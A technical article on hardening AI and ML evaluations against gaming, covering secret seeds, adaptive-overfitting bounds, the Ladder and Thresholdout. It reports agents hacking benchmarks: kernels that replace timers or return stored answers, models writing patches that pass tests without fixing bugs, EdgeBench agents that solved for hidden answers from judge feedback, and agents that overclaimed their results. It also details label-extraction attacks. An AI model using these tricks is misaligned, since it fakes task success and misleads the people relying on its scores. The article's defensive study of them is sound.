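Fresh inputs matter a lot in speed tests. Developers increasingly use AI agents to write faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. If a test uses the same inputs to check a kernel and to time it, the kernel can look up stored answers instead of computing them, as in the warm-up probe that Shao and colleagues constructed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, found such lookups in 67 ordinary submissions, 1.6% of the total. Secret inputs that first appear in the timed run would prevent this, as long as the judge also checks the timed outputs.

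They would do little against the other tricks in *SOL-ExecBench*. In 259 submissions the kernel used lower precision than the task required, in 134 it replaced functions such as the timer, and in 100 it sent work through a separate GPU queue that the timer did not record. The benchmark rejected 14.5% of all submissions.

A new seed usually changes the numbers but not the kind of input. A kernel that works only for small numbers will pass under every seed if the generator never produces large ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) therefore uses a hidden test suite with four input distributions. It also uses two language models to check the winning kernels for remaining tricks.

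Public contests face the same attacks on a larger scale. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes kernel competitions whose evaluation code anyone can read. Some entries manipulated the timer, and others got physically impossible scores. KernelGuard combines fixed rules, a check against the hardware's physical limits and a language-model judge, whose most confident findings become new rules. After its introduction, hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 entries to 0.37% of 40,998. This was a before-and-after comparison in live contests, so different entrants or undetected hacks may explain some of the fall.

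These defences would work without a secret seed, but a contest with public code could add one. Each test case would have a public seed p, which contestants could use for practice. For the ranking, the organiser would use HMAC(s, p) as the seed, where s is a secret it committed to before the contest. Publishing s afterwards would let everyone recreate the inputs used for the ranking.

### Secrecy does not repair a weak test

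Suppose the robot's check counts only falls. A robot that learns to stand still and brace against the push can pass all 100 episodes under any seed, even if the validator keeps the seed secret. If the check is the reward, the robot may well learn to do this first, because standing is easier than walking. The validator also has to require the robot to travel a minimum distance.

Software tests have similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with tests used to judge whether an agent has fixed them. For each task, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests that the fix had to pass and the beginning of the correct fix, then tried to write a patch that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

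Its patches passed on 14 tasks (28.6%). On three of those, the model had only reproduced the correct fix. On the other 11 (22.4% of all tasks), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, since a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 57.8% over three runs.

A patch that behaves differently from the correct fix is not always wrong. Only 4 of the 11 tasks had a Sonnet 4 patch that differed from the correct fix on an input mentioned in the bug report. Some of the patches also depended on knowing the tests, such as one that worked only for the exact file names in the test. Hiding the tests would make such a patch harder to write on purpose, but an agent could still arrive at one through repeated rewards.

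These attackers had instructions to cheat, so Rajan also looked at ordinary training data. The developers of a coding model had trained it on 5,016 runs of other agents, keeping each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the correct fix, and 169 of them gave a different result from that fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong and most of the others to be harmless, for instance because they changed only the order of the output. A second model's review put the share of wrong patches between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels.

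One of the wrong patches recognised the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a table. A secret seed would have stopped it. Another patch removed security checks from a login service and passed because the tests did not include an insecure login, so a secret seed would not have helped.

It is less clear how much such examples harm the trained model. Rajan makes no claim about this and cites one preregistered experiment in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points.

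Validators can look for weak tests without an attacker. *Veritas* (2026) takes a correct fix, removes one block of changes at a time and runs the tests on what is left. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with carefully hand-written tests, at least one incomplete fix still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. Some of the missing blocks may have been unimportant, so a person should look at each case, but the method uses few resources and needs only the correct fix.

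Repairing a test to catch wrong answers can make it reject correct ones. In Rajan's work, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to catch wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. Each new test therefore has to pass on a known correct answer and fail on the wrong one it is meant to catch. The validator should repair and check the tests before committing to the test set, because later repairs make the old and new scores hard to compare.

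## How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

An adaptive query is a submission that an agent or its developer chooses based on earlier scores from the same hidden test. If the validator tests the robot's controller every hour and the developer uses each result to decide what to try next, every submission after the first is an adaptive query. One score reveals very little, because a developer who learns that the robot fell in 7 of 100 hidden episodes doesn't know which seven. But several hundred scores can reveal most of the test, even if nobody leaks the seed.

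### Why the usual error bound fails

Suppose the hidden test consists of n yes/no questions, which the validator drew at random from a large pool. An agent's measured accuracy is its score on those n questions, and its true accuracy is the score it would get on the whole pool. If a developer picks k agents before seeing any scores, then with probability at least 1 − δ all k measured accuracies lie within

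ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of the true ones. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for one agent, 7.3 for a thousand agents and 9.4 for a million. The number of agents matters little because it appears inside a logarithm.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015) why the bound does not cover adaptive queries. The bound adds up, over the k agents, the probability that the questions happen to suit each agent unusually well or badly. This works only if the list of agents does not depend on the questions. Hardt points out in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) that an adaptive developer breaks this independence, because each score carries some information about the questions into the next agent.

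The first score can take 1,001 values, and each might lead the developer to submit a different second agent. That allows about a million possible third agents, a billion possible fourth agents, and so on. A bound that covers every agent the developer might have submitted must count them all. The logarithm of their number grows in proportion to k, so the margin grows roughly as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). By the hundredth submission, the margin is 59 points, too wide to be a useful guarantee.

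That figure is only an upper limit. To find out how much damage a developer can really do, Blum and Hardt designed an attack.

### The majority-vote attack

The attacker knows nothing about the subject and never reads the questions. The version below is slightly stronger than the original.

1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit each sheet.
2. If a sheet scores below half, flip all its answers. It would now score above half.
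3. For each question, take the answer that most of the resulting sheets give.

Here is the attack on five questions with three sheets.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Sheet A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Sheet B | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Sheet B, flipped | no | no | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Sheet C | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
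| Majority of A, flipped B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 5 |

With so few sheets the result is usually less tidy, but the same thing happens on average. Voting cancels many of the mistakes because each sheet is right slightly more often than wrong and the sheets are wrong on different questions.

For a sheet of n answers filled in by coin tosses, let D be the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. D has mean zero and standard deviation √n. Flipping the answers on every sheet with more wrong than right turns D into |D|, whose mean is √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. The chance of being right on each question then exceeds the chance of being wrong by about 0.8/√n. With 1,000 questions this advantage is 0.025, so a sheet has a 51.3% chance of being right on any given question.

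Now take one question and count the votes of all k sheets, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The total has mean 0.8k/√n and standard deviation close to √k. The majority is right when the total is positive, which happens with probability

Φ((0.8k/√n) / √k) = Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With n = 1,000, the expected score is about 0.60 after 100 submissions, 0.79 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. On any other questions from the pool, the final sheet would still score 50%.

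Keeping only the best sheet does much less harm than combining them. The best of 1,000 random sheets would score about 55%, within the 7.3-point margin for agents chosen in advance. Combining the sheets produces an error of 29 points because the attacker uses information from every score. While k is small compared with n, this error is close to √(k/n)/π, so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles it.

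Blum and Hardt's original attack throws away the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them. It therefore uses only about half the submissions, and would reach 71% instead of 79% after 1,000. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker didn't need to know which ones. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at one half. Kaggle, which hosts many machine-learning contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places. That was too fine to stop the attack, which tolerates errors of about 1/√n, or 0.016 in this test.

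A test of 100 robot episodes is small enough to attack in days. Suppose the sideways push comes from the left in some episodes and from the right in others, and a robot that braces the wrong way always falls. A controller that can recognise each episode by its slope can store a guess about the direction of each push. After 100 hourly scores, or just over four days, the attack would get about 79% of the directions right, though the robot would have learned nothing about reacting to a push.

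### Leakage from more detailed feedback

The version with flipping uses only whether each sheet scored above or below half. A more detailed report can reveal more. The table shows the most that a report can reveal, in bits, for a test of 100 yes/no questions. One bit is the answer to one yes/no question.

| What the validator reports | Possible reports | Most that one report can reveal |
|---|---|---|
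| Above or below half | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of right answers | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| AUC, with 55 yes and 45 no labels | 2,476 | 11.3 bits |
| A mark for every question | 2^100 | 100 bits |

With an exact score, an attacker can submit any answer sheet, change one answer and see whether the score goes up or down. This reveals one hidden answer per submission, so 1,001 submissions give a perfect score on 1,000 questions. The majority vote reaches only 79% with the same number of submissions, though it does better in the first few hundred and doesn't need exact scores.

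AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for yes/no predictions. The contestant gives every example a number, which is higher if a yes seems more likely. The organiser pairs every true yes with every true no and reports the share of pairs in which the yes has the higher number. Random numbers score about 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) shows that one such score can reveal every label in a four-example test. The contestant submits the numbers 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and learns that the AUC is 0.75. This score is possible only if the number of yes-no pairs is divisible by four, so there must be two yeses and two noes. Exactly one of the four pairs is in the wrong order, which happens only if the example with 0.5 is a yes and the one with 0.6 is a no. The labels are therefore yes, no, yes,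 no. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels produce it. If the contestant had submitted yes-or-no answers and learned that three of the four were right, four sets of labels would still have been possible.

A single score reveals less of a larger test. In Whitehill's second example, the test has 100 labels, 55 yes and 45 no, and a contestant who knows these totals scores an AUC of 0.985. There are 55 × 45 = 2,475 yes-no pairs, so about 37 are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked examples were a yes, it would rank below at least 38 noes, which is too many mistakes, so all seven must be noes. By the same argument, the 17 highest-ranked examples must all be yeses, so the contestant learns 24 labels from one score.

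The contestant had presumably guessed most of those 24 labels correctly already, so the contestant gains more certainty than accuracy. But a contestant who is certain of some test labels can train on them. Whitehill also describes an attack that doesn't require the totals and instead considers every set of labels that would give the reported AUC. In a simulation with 16 examples, this attack improved the guesses slightly on average. The number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the test, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical.

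### Three cases from EdgeBench

Agents have found attacks like these without help. An appendix to *EdgeBench* describes three cases from the benchmark's development in which repeated scoring inflated the result. ByteDance later revised or excluded the affected tasks, so the cases show that agents can find such attacks, but they provide little evidence of how often agents do so.

In the first case, the task was to predict the wake behind a cylinder, which is the disturbed flow that forms when a fluid passes it. After each submission, the judge reported the absolute error for every hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors as equations and solved for the hidden answers. It then submitted a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165.

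Suppose, for example, that a case has two hidden numbers between 0 and 10, and the judge reports their total error. The agent submits 0 and 0, and the error is 7, so the hidden numbers add up to 7. It then submits 10 and 0, and the error rises to 13. If the first hidden number is y, its error went from y to 10 − y, an increase of 10 − 2y. This equals 6, so y is 2 and the other number is 5. A case with 400 numbers would take 400 submissions, but the agent could solve all the cases at the same time because the judge reports each one separately. Something like this may be why the EdgeBench agent needed hundreds of submissions.

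Detailed feedback also helps agents that work as intended. In EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, the judge scored five parts of the analysis separately. The agent saw that its estimate of the two objects' velocity and separation was the weakest part and concentrated on it. Over 17 submissions in one hour, it raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0. Much of the work was adjusting the assumed masses until the score improved. When a task has a single fixed answer, it is hard to tell whether an agent is learning from feedback or extracting the answer from the judge's scores.

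The second case is the simulated walker that scored 301.5 on the judge's hidden test, a single fixed episode (n = 1), but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. A score of 300 counts as solving this obstacle course. Because the same controller always got the same score on the hidden test, an agent could keep every change that raised the score. In another run, the agent wrote a small controller by hand and searched for the settings that scored best under the judge's formula.

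Drawing new conditions for each submission is the obvious remedy, but it needs rules too, as the third case shows. There, the NetHack agent removed a fixed seed and got a best score of 1,501 over 311 submissions, against a mean of 484. Some of that gap may reflect real improvement, since the agent could change its program between submissions, but repeated submission would have raised the best score even if the program had never changed.

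Ranking agents by their best score can put the worse agent far ahead. Suppose two agents' scores follow bell curves, one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, the other with a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 300. The best of 311 runs typically lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the first agent's best would be around 645 and the second's around 1,320. Submitting many runs to get a high best score is grinding by resubmission, and a commitment does not prevent it. If every run's seed came from a committed secret, an auditor could rebuild all 311 dungeons but would only confirm that the score of 1,501 was genuine.

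The rules therefore have to say which runs count. A validator can fix the number of scored runs in advance and report their average.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Adaptive overfitting is the gap between measured and true performance that comes from reusing a test set. Theory suggests it should be common in contests with thousands of submissions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for it in 120 Kaggle competitions and found very little (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

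Kaggle divides each hidden test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winners. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones. Each competition in the analysis had at least 1,000 submissions, and the busiest had about 35,000. In most competitions, the two scores agreed closely. In the four busiest competitions scored by accuracy, the gap among the top 10% of submissions was at most about one percentage point. In one of these, a speech-recognition contest, the top submissions tended to do slightly better on the private part.

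There were some signs of adaptation. If chance alone explained the gaps, large ones should have been equally rare in all groups of submissions. They were more common among the top 10% than among each team's first submissions, which could not yet have adapted to the scores. But with a large test set, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One had only 90 examples in its public part. Roelofs and colleagues explain in their appendix that another's test data were brain recordings from just seven people, which the organisers had not divided at random. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

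One reason so little went wrong is that a contest's tens of thousands of submissions are spread across many teams, so no one person makes tens of thousands of adaptive queries. Blum and Hardt analysed a photo-quality contest in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, an average of about nine per team. The public part had 3,600 examples. Even if the contest had used a yes/no test and a team had used all nine submissions for the majority-vote attack, the team's score would have risen by only about 1.6 points.

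Contestants also had little to gain from submitting random answer sheets, because the public score did not decide the final result and those sheets would have used up submissions that a team could use for real models. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that organisers of every contest likewise judge contestants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

### Whether the Kaggle result applies to agents

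In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and training a small language model. One agent, the explorer, improved its model using scores from a hidden validation set, much as a Kaggle contestant does. A second agent summarised the explorer's method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, which had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code, then tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data.

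A summary of only 32 tokens was largely enough to reproduce the explorer's performance. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, yet 16 tokens were enough, though performance dropped sharply with 8. A summary that short can hold the names of a few standard techniques but not the answers to thousands of validation examples, so the explorer's gains must have come mostly from methods that also work on new data.

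When Bertran and colleagues instead gave the explorers the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when another agent worked from the short summary. The same model can therefore overfit heavily when it has the validation data and that instruction, but the experiment doesn't show what an agent with the same instruction would do if it saw only scores.

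Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied coding agents that wrote programs to play games, including an unpublished dungeon game. The agents chose their own tests and could use as many seeds as they liked. A hidden exam then tested the programs on 80 other seeds. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the agent's last round of tests included only seeds it had already used. The agents' final claims about their programs exceeded the exam result in 18 of 21 cases.

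Scores from the agents' own tests were less misleading than those claims. Across models and settings, they were too high about as often as too low. Reusing the seeds seems to have done harm by narrowing what the agents worked on. When Huang and Xiao replaced the test seeds partway through a session and changed nothing else, success on the exam rose by 12.4 percentage points. They started twelve pairs of sessions, and the exam result improved in all nine that finished.

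Reusing seeds also exaggerated the benefit of selecting among saved versions. Choosing the best saved version of each program on the exam seeds and scoring it on the same seeds gave an apparent median gain of 0.05 over the version the agent had submitted. When Huang and Xiao chose the version on half the seeds and scored it on the other half, the gain fell to 0.01.

The Kaggle result probably applies to an agent that builds ordinary models, makes a few dozen submissions and gets a single score from a test set of many thousands of examples. In the EdgeBench cases, by contrast, one agent made hundreds of submissions, the tests were small or the feedback was detailed, and the agent was trying to raise the score it could see. A reward check that supplies the training reward is closer to the EdgeBench cases than to a Kaggle contest.

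How much repeated scores reveal also depends on the form of the answers. ARC's organisers reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, far more than needed to recover 100 yes/no answers. But ARC answers are whole grids, and a random guess at one almost never earns a point, so random submissions would reveal almost nothing. A walking test that measures distance is much easier to learn from because it gives some credit for nearly any behaviour.

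Making the test larger helps, but a validator would need about 500,000 yes/no questions to keep the majority-vote attack from inflating a score by more than one percentage point over 500 submissions. It is much easier to report less about each submission.

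## Limiting what each score reveals

A validator that answers only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per submission. Twenty such answers can form 2^20 sequences, or about a million, so they can lead to at most that many different final agents. An error bound can cover all of these agents with only a modest increase in the margin of error.

### A budget in bits

Suppose the hidden test has n randomly drawn cases and scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the developer's whole method, including any random choices, is fixed in advance, so that only the validator's answers can change the final agent. Let B be the total number of bits those answers carry. The argument has three steps.

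1. At most 2^B final agents are possible, and the list of them does not depend on the hidden test.
2. For any one agent on the list, the probability that its hidden score exceeds its true performance by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages.
3. The probability that this happens to at least one agent on the list is therefore at most 2^B × e^(−2nε²).

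Setting the last expression equal to d and solving for ε gives the budget. With probability at least 1 − d, the hidden score overstates the final agent's true performance by at most

ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)).

The third step applies a general rule that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). B bits of feedback can multiply the probability of a misleading result by at most 2^B. The table gives the margin for 10,000 cases and d = 0.05.

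| Bits of feedback | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 |

In the last row, every training step receives an answer. A run of 10,000 steps with one bit per step has a margin of 59 percentage points. If each step receives the exact score, which can carry 13.3 bits, the formula gives a margin above 2, although no score can exceed 1. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, likewise conclude that a hidden test guarantees nothing once the number of adaptive queries reaches the number of cases. Even with one-bit answers, the validator would need about 3.9 million cases to reduce this run's margin to three points. A check that supplies the training reward should therefore use fresh episodes.

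The same rule applies to a perfect score. A robot that falls in 5% of episodes has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 without a fall. After three pass/fail answers about those 100 episodes, the upper bound on that chance rises to 8 × 0.6%, or about 5%. After eight answers, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Offsetting each further bit requires about 13.5 extra episodes, because 0.95^13.5 is about one half.

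Answers that are nearly always the same reveal much less than one bit each. In a method that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate, the developer asks yes-or-no questions about the hidden test, and the validator stops after a fixed number of alarms. If it allows 1,000 questions and five alarms, there are about 8.3 trillion possible sequences of answers, or about 2^43. The 1,000 answers therefore use 43 bits of the budget, and the margin on 10,000 cases is 4 points instead of 19.

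### The Ladder

The Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt, also reveals fewer bits by rarely giving a new score. The validator chooses a step size η and shows the developer only the best score so far.

1. Compute the hidden score of the new submission.
2. If it beats the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

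Suppose the step is one point and five controllers stay upright in 87.7%, 88.2%, 89.1%, 88.8% and 90.4% of the hidden episodes. The developer sees 88, 88, 89, 89 and 90. The second controller is better than the first, but not by enough to change the displayed score.

The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, because every rise is at least one step. A complete record of the answers only has to list when each rise happened and what the new score was, which takes at most

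B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η)

bits after k submissions. A smaller step gives a more precise display but allows more rises, and so uses more bits. With the best compromise, the error is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The error here is the gap between the displayed score and the true performance of the best agent submitted so far. The Ladder gives no guarantee about the other agents.

With 10,000 cases and a step of 0.05, the counting argument guarantees an error of at most about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. The bound hardly depends on the number of submissions, but 16 points is still a wide margin. Greater precision requires many more cases because the error shrinks only with the cube root of their number. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) estimates that a precision of 0.1 takes roughly 1,000 cases and a precision of 0.01 takes a million.

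The Ladder performs much better against the majority-vote attack than its guarantee implies. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack inflated the displayed score by no more than chance would explain, given the number of random answer sheets submitted. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so k random sheets produce only about log k records for the attacker to combine.

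Bertran and colleagues tested whether such limited feedback is still useful to an honest developer. They told their research agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. Across their datasets, agents with this one bit did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. On the classification tasks, the limited feedback also supported valid confidence intervals narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones.

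### Attacks on the Ladder

Because the best step size is hard to know in advance, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step size itself. It compares the new submission with the current best one on each case, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n.

Zheng found a way around this. The attacker submits an answer sheet that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. If both answers were wrong, the swap corrects two. A change to two answers only has to improve the score by more than about 1.4 correct answers, so the displayed score rises and the attacker keeps the swap. Correcting a single answer would not have worked, because a change to one answer has to improve the score by more than one correct answer. A fixed step much larger than 1/n blocks both tricks.

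Hardt found a weakness in the fixed-step version too. The majority-vote attack fails because the attacker soon stops beating their previous best score. But an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy cases can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few with each submission. Their score keeps rising, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores, which carry information about the attacker's guesses on the hard cases.

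Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison and to every score it releases. This reduces the error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight. Hardt also proved that an algorithm can't beat the n^(−1/3) rate if the scores it releases stay very close to the real hidden scores. In simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or three percentage points for a test of 10,000 cases, removed most of the harm.

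Small tests need even more care. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues organise contests in biomedicine, where a hidden set may contain a few hundred patients or fewer. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who submits one model for each available measurement and keeps the measurement whose model caused the last rise on the Ladder. The attacker then tries adding each remaining measurement to the one kept, and repeats the process. On simulated data where no measurement was really connected to the outcome, ten rounds brought the displayed error down to about 0.4. On new data the error would have been about 1, no better than always guessing the average.

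LadderBoot, a variant by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, hides the exact position of each rise. It samples the hidden cases with replacement, so some cases repeat and others are left out, and computes the score on that sample. It does this b times and releases the average score. With b = 10, the attacker could no longer find the rises reliably, but with b = 100 the noise was too small to hide them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that an attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the answers, so the validator also has to reject duplicates.

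### The reusable holdout

A developer usually already has a training score and mainly needs to know whether to believe it. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout procedure of Dwork and colleagues, reveals little more than that.

1. The validator sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget of alarms.
2. For each submission, it computes the average score on the training cases and on the hidden cases.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus a little random noise, it returns the training score, which the developer already knows.
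4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score plus fresh noise and deducts one alarm from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, meaning that replacing any one hidden case barely changes the probability of any released score. For a test of 10,000 cases with Laplace noise of scale 0.01, replacing one case changes that probability by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%. Because the scores hardly depend on any single case, a developer cannot use them to fit individual cases.

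Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a training set and a hidden set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had a random label and 10,000 random measurements. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. With an ordinary hidden set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the hidden set gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

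The number of submissions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of alarms stays well below n². Answering every question about the hidden data is harder than only raising alarms. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) shows that, at a fixed accuracy, about √k cases are enough to answer k adaptive questions, and that under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient method can do this with substantially fewer.

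For the walking robot, the training score could come from practice episodes with public seeds. A controller that has learned when the push comes in those episodes will score worse on the hidden ones and set off an alarm. But Thresholdout would not detect a robot that stands still, because that robot scores equally well on both sets of episodes.

### Noise that an auditor can reproduce

Adding noise to scores makes them harder to check by replay. Suppose the validator reports 92.8% and an auditor later reruns the controller and gets 91.2%. If the validator drew the noise at random and kept no record, the auditor cannot tell whether the extra 1.6 points were noise or favouritism. A record would not be enough to tell, because the validator could have chosen a convenient value and written it down.

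The validator can avoid both problems by deriving the noise from the committed seed s. If h is the hash of the submitted file, it computes

HMAC(s, "noise" ‖ h)

and turns the output into a number u between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then converts u into Laplace noise of scale b:

noise = b ln(2u) if u is below 1/2, and −b ln(2(1 − u)) otherwise.

For b = 0.01 and u = 0.9, the noise is −0.01 × ln(0.2), or about 0.016, which accounts for the 1.6 points. After the reveal, the auditor can repeat the calculation for every score. Thresholdout needs several noise values per submission, so each one needs its own label in place of "noise".

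Using the file's hash also means that the same controller always receives the same noise, so submitting it 100 times and averaging the scores doesn't remove the noise. A developer can get around this by changing an unimportant byte, which changes the hash. Deriving the noise from the controller's results in the hidden episodes would prevent this but create another leak, because two identical answers would suggest that a change to the controller had made no difference in any hidden episode. Capping the number of submissions is simpler and safer.

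Derived noise looks random only to someone who doesn't know s, so the privacy guarantee now depends on the security of HMAC. Once the validator reveals s, anyone can subtract the noise from every past score, so the validator should reveal s only when it also retires the test cases. The basic Ladder avoids these complications because it uses no noise and always gives the same answers to the same submissions.

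### Submission limits

A validator can also set a limit on the total number of bits revealed and choose how to use them. The table shows what 100 bits allow on a test with 10,000 pass/fail cases, where revealing that many bits gives a margin of six points.

| Report for each submission | Most bits it can carry | Submissions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 100 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 22 |
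| Exact number of passes | 13.3 | 7 |
| Result of every case | 10,000 | 0 |

A check's running time can also reveal how the agent performed. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a check that finishes early reveals that the robot fell often. The validator can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. It also needs to limit what error messages reveal.

After finding the attacks on its early tasks, ByteDance added several of these limits to *EdgeBench*. It combined or removed detailed feedback, capped the number of submissions, and imposed cooldowns (minimum waiting times between submissions). A cooldown alone slows an attack without making it less effective. If the validator accepted one submission a day instead of one an hour, the majority-vote attack on 100 robot episodes would take 100 days instead of four.

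A small hidden test provides little information, even when only its total score is released. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves an agent and releases only the overall pass rate on its hidden cases. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this agreement as evidence that the improvement was real, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes. The other hidden sets had four to eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that sets this small can reveal little except gross failure.

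When scores vary from run to run, the validator should report the average over many hidden seeds instead of the best run. In the earlier example of two agents with means of 500 and 450, the average of 311 runs would typically be within about 3 points of the true mean for the steady agent and within about 17 for the erratic one. The better agent would therefore almost certainly have the higher average.

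All these limits fail if a developer can open more accounts. Zheng extended the Ladder's error bound to a participant with M accounts and found that it is of order (M log k / n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double the bound. With a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary scoreboard. The validator has to count every attempt under one verified identity, including runs that crash after returning some feedback. NoCherry similarly accepts only one list under each name.

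### New seeds or the same test

A validator with a test generator can draw a new seed for each epoch, which stops leakage from accumulating. What the developer learned about one epoch's episodes doesn't help predict the next epoch's, so only the bits leaked in the current epoch count towards the margin.

Using new episodes each week makes scores from different weeks harder to compare. Suppose one controller falls in 5% of episodes, and an improved version avoids a fifth of those falls without adding new ones, which is a one-point improvement. If both are tested on the same 1,000 episodes, the difference between their scores typically varies by about 0.3 points by chance, so the improvement stands out. The variation rises to about 0.9 points if each is tested on a different 1,000, and a one-point difference could easily be luck. The validator can fix this by running last week's controller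 again on the new episodes, which doubles the amount of simulation.

Rotation also lets auditors check the results sooner, because the validator can open each seed at the end of its epoch. With a single fixed test, auditors have to wait until the validator retires it. A hash chain can supply the whole series of seeds from one commitment. An opened seed can't serve as a hidden test again, but its episodes make good practice material.

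The choice is harder for hand-written questions, because the validator has to divide a limited stock. Splitting 10,000 questions into ten sets of 1,000 raises the margin for a single score from 1.2 to 3.9 points. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) suggests choosing by the number of rounds of adaptivity. A round is a batch of questions that the analyst chooses before seeing any of that batch's answers. Separate sets are better for two rounds, and one large set with noisy answers is better for many. A developer who submits 50 agents at once and then 50 more has used only two rounds.

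### A schedule for the walking robot

For example, a developer might train the robot's controller for twelve weeks and give it a final test in the thirteenth. An episode counts as a success only if the robot stays upright and covers a minimum distance.

| Test | Episodes | What the developer learns | When the seed opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Unlimited | Everything | Public from the start |
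| Weekly check | 10,000 new ones each week | Yes or no, for up to five submissions at least a day apart | End of the week |
| Final test | 10,000, used once | The number of failures | After the result |

In the weekly check, the developer states a limit with each submission, such as "fails in fewer than 8% of episodes", and the validator answers yes or no. The developer can lower the limit as the robot improves, and each answer still reveals only one bit. With five answers a week, the margin is 1.8 points. If the validator used the same 10,000 episodes for all twelve weeks, the developer would receive 60 bits about them and the margin would grow to 4.7 points.

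Each submission needs about 28 hours of simulated walking, which 30 processors can finish in under an hour even if the simulator runs no faster than real time.

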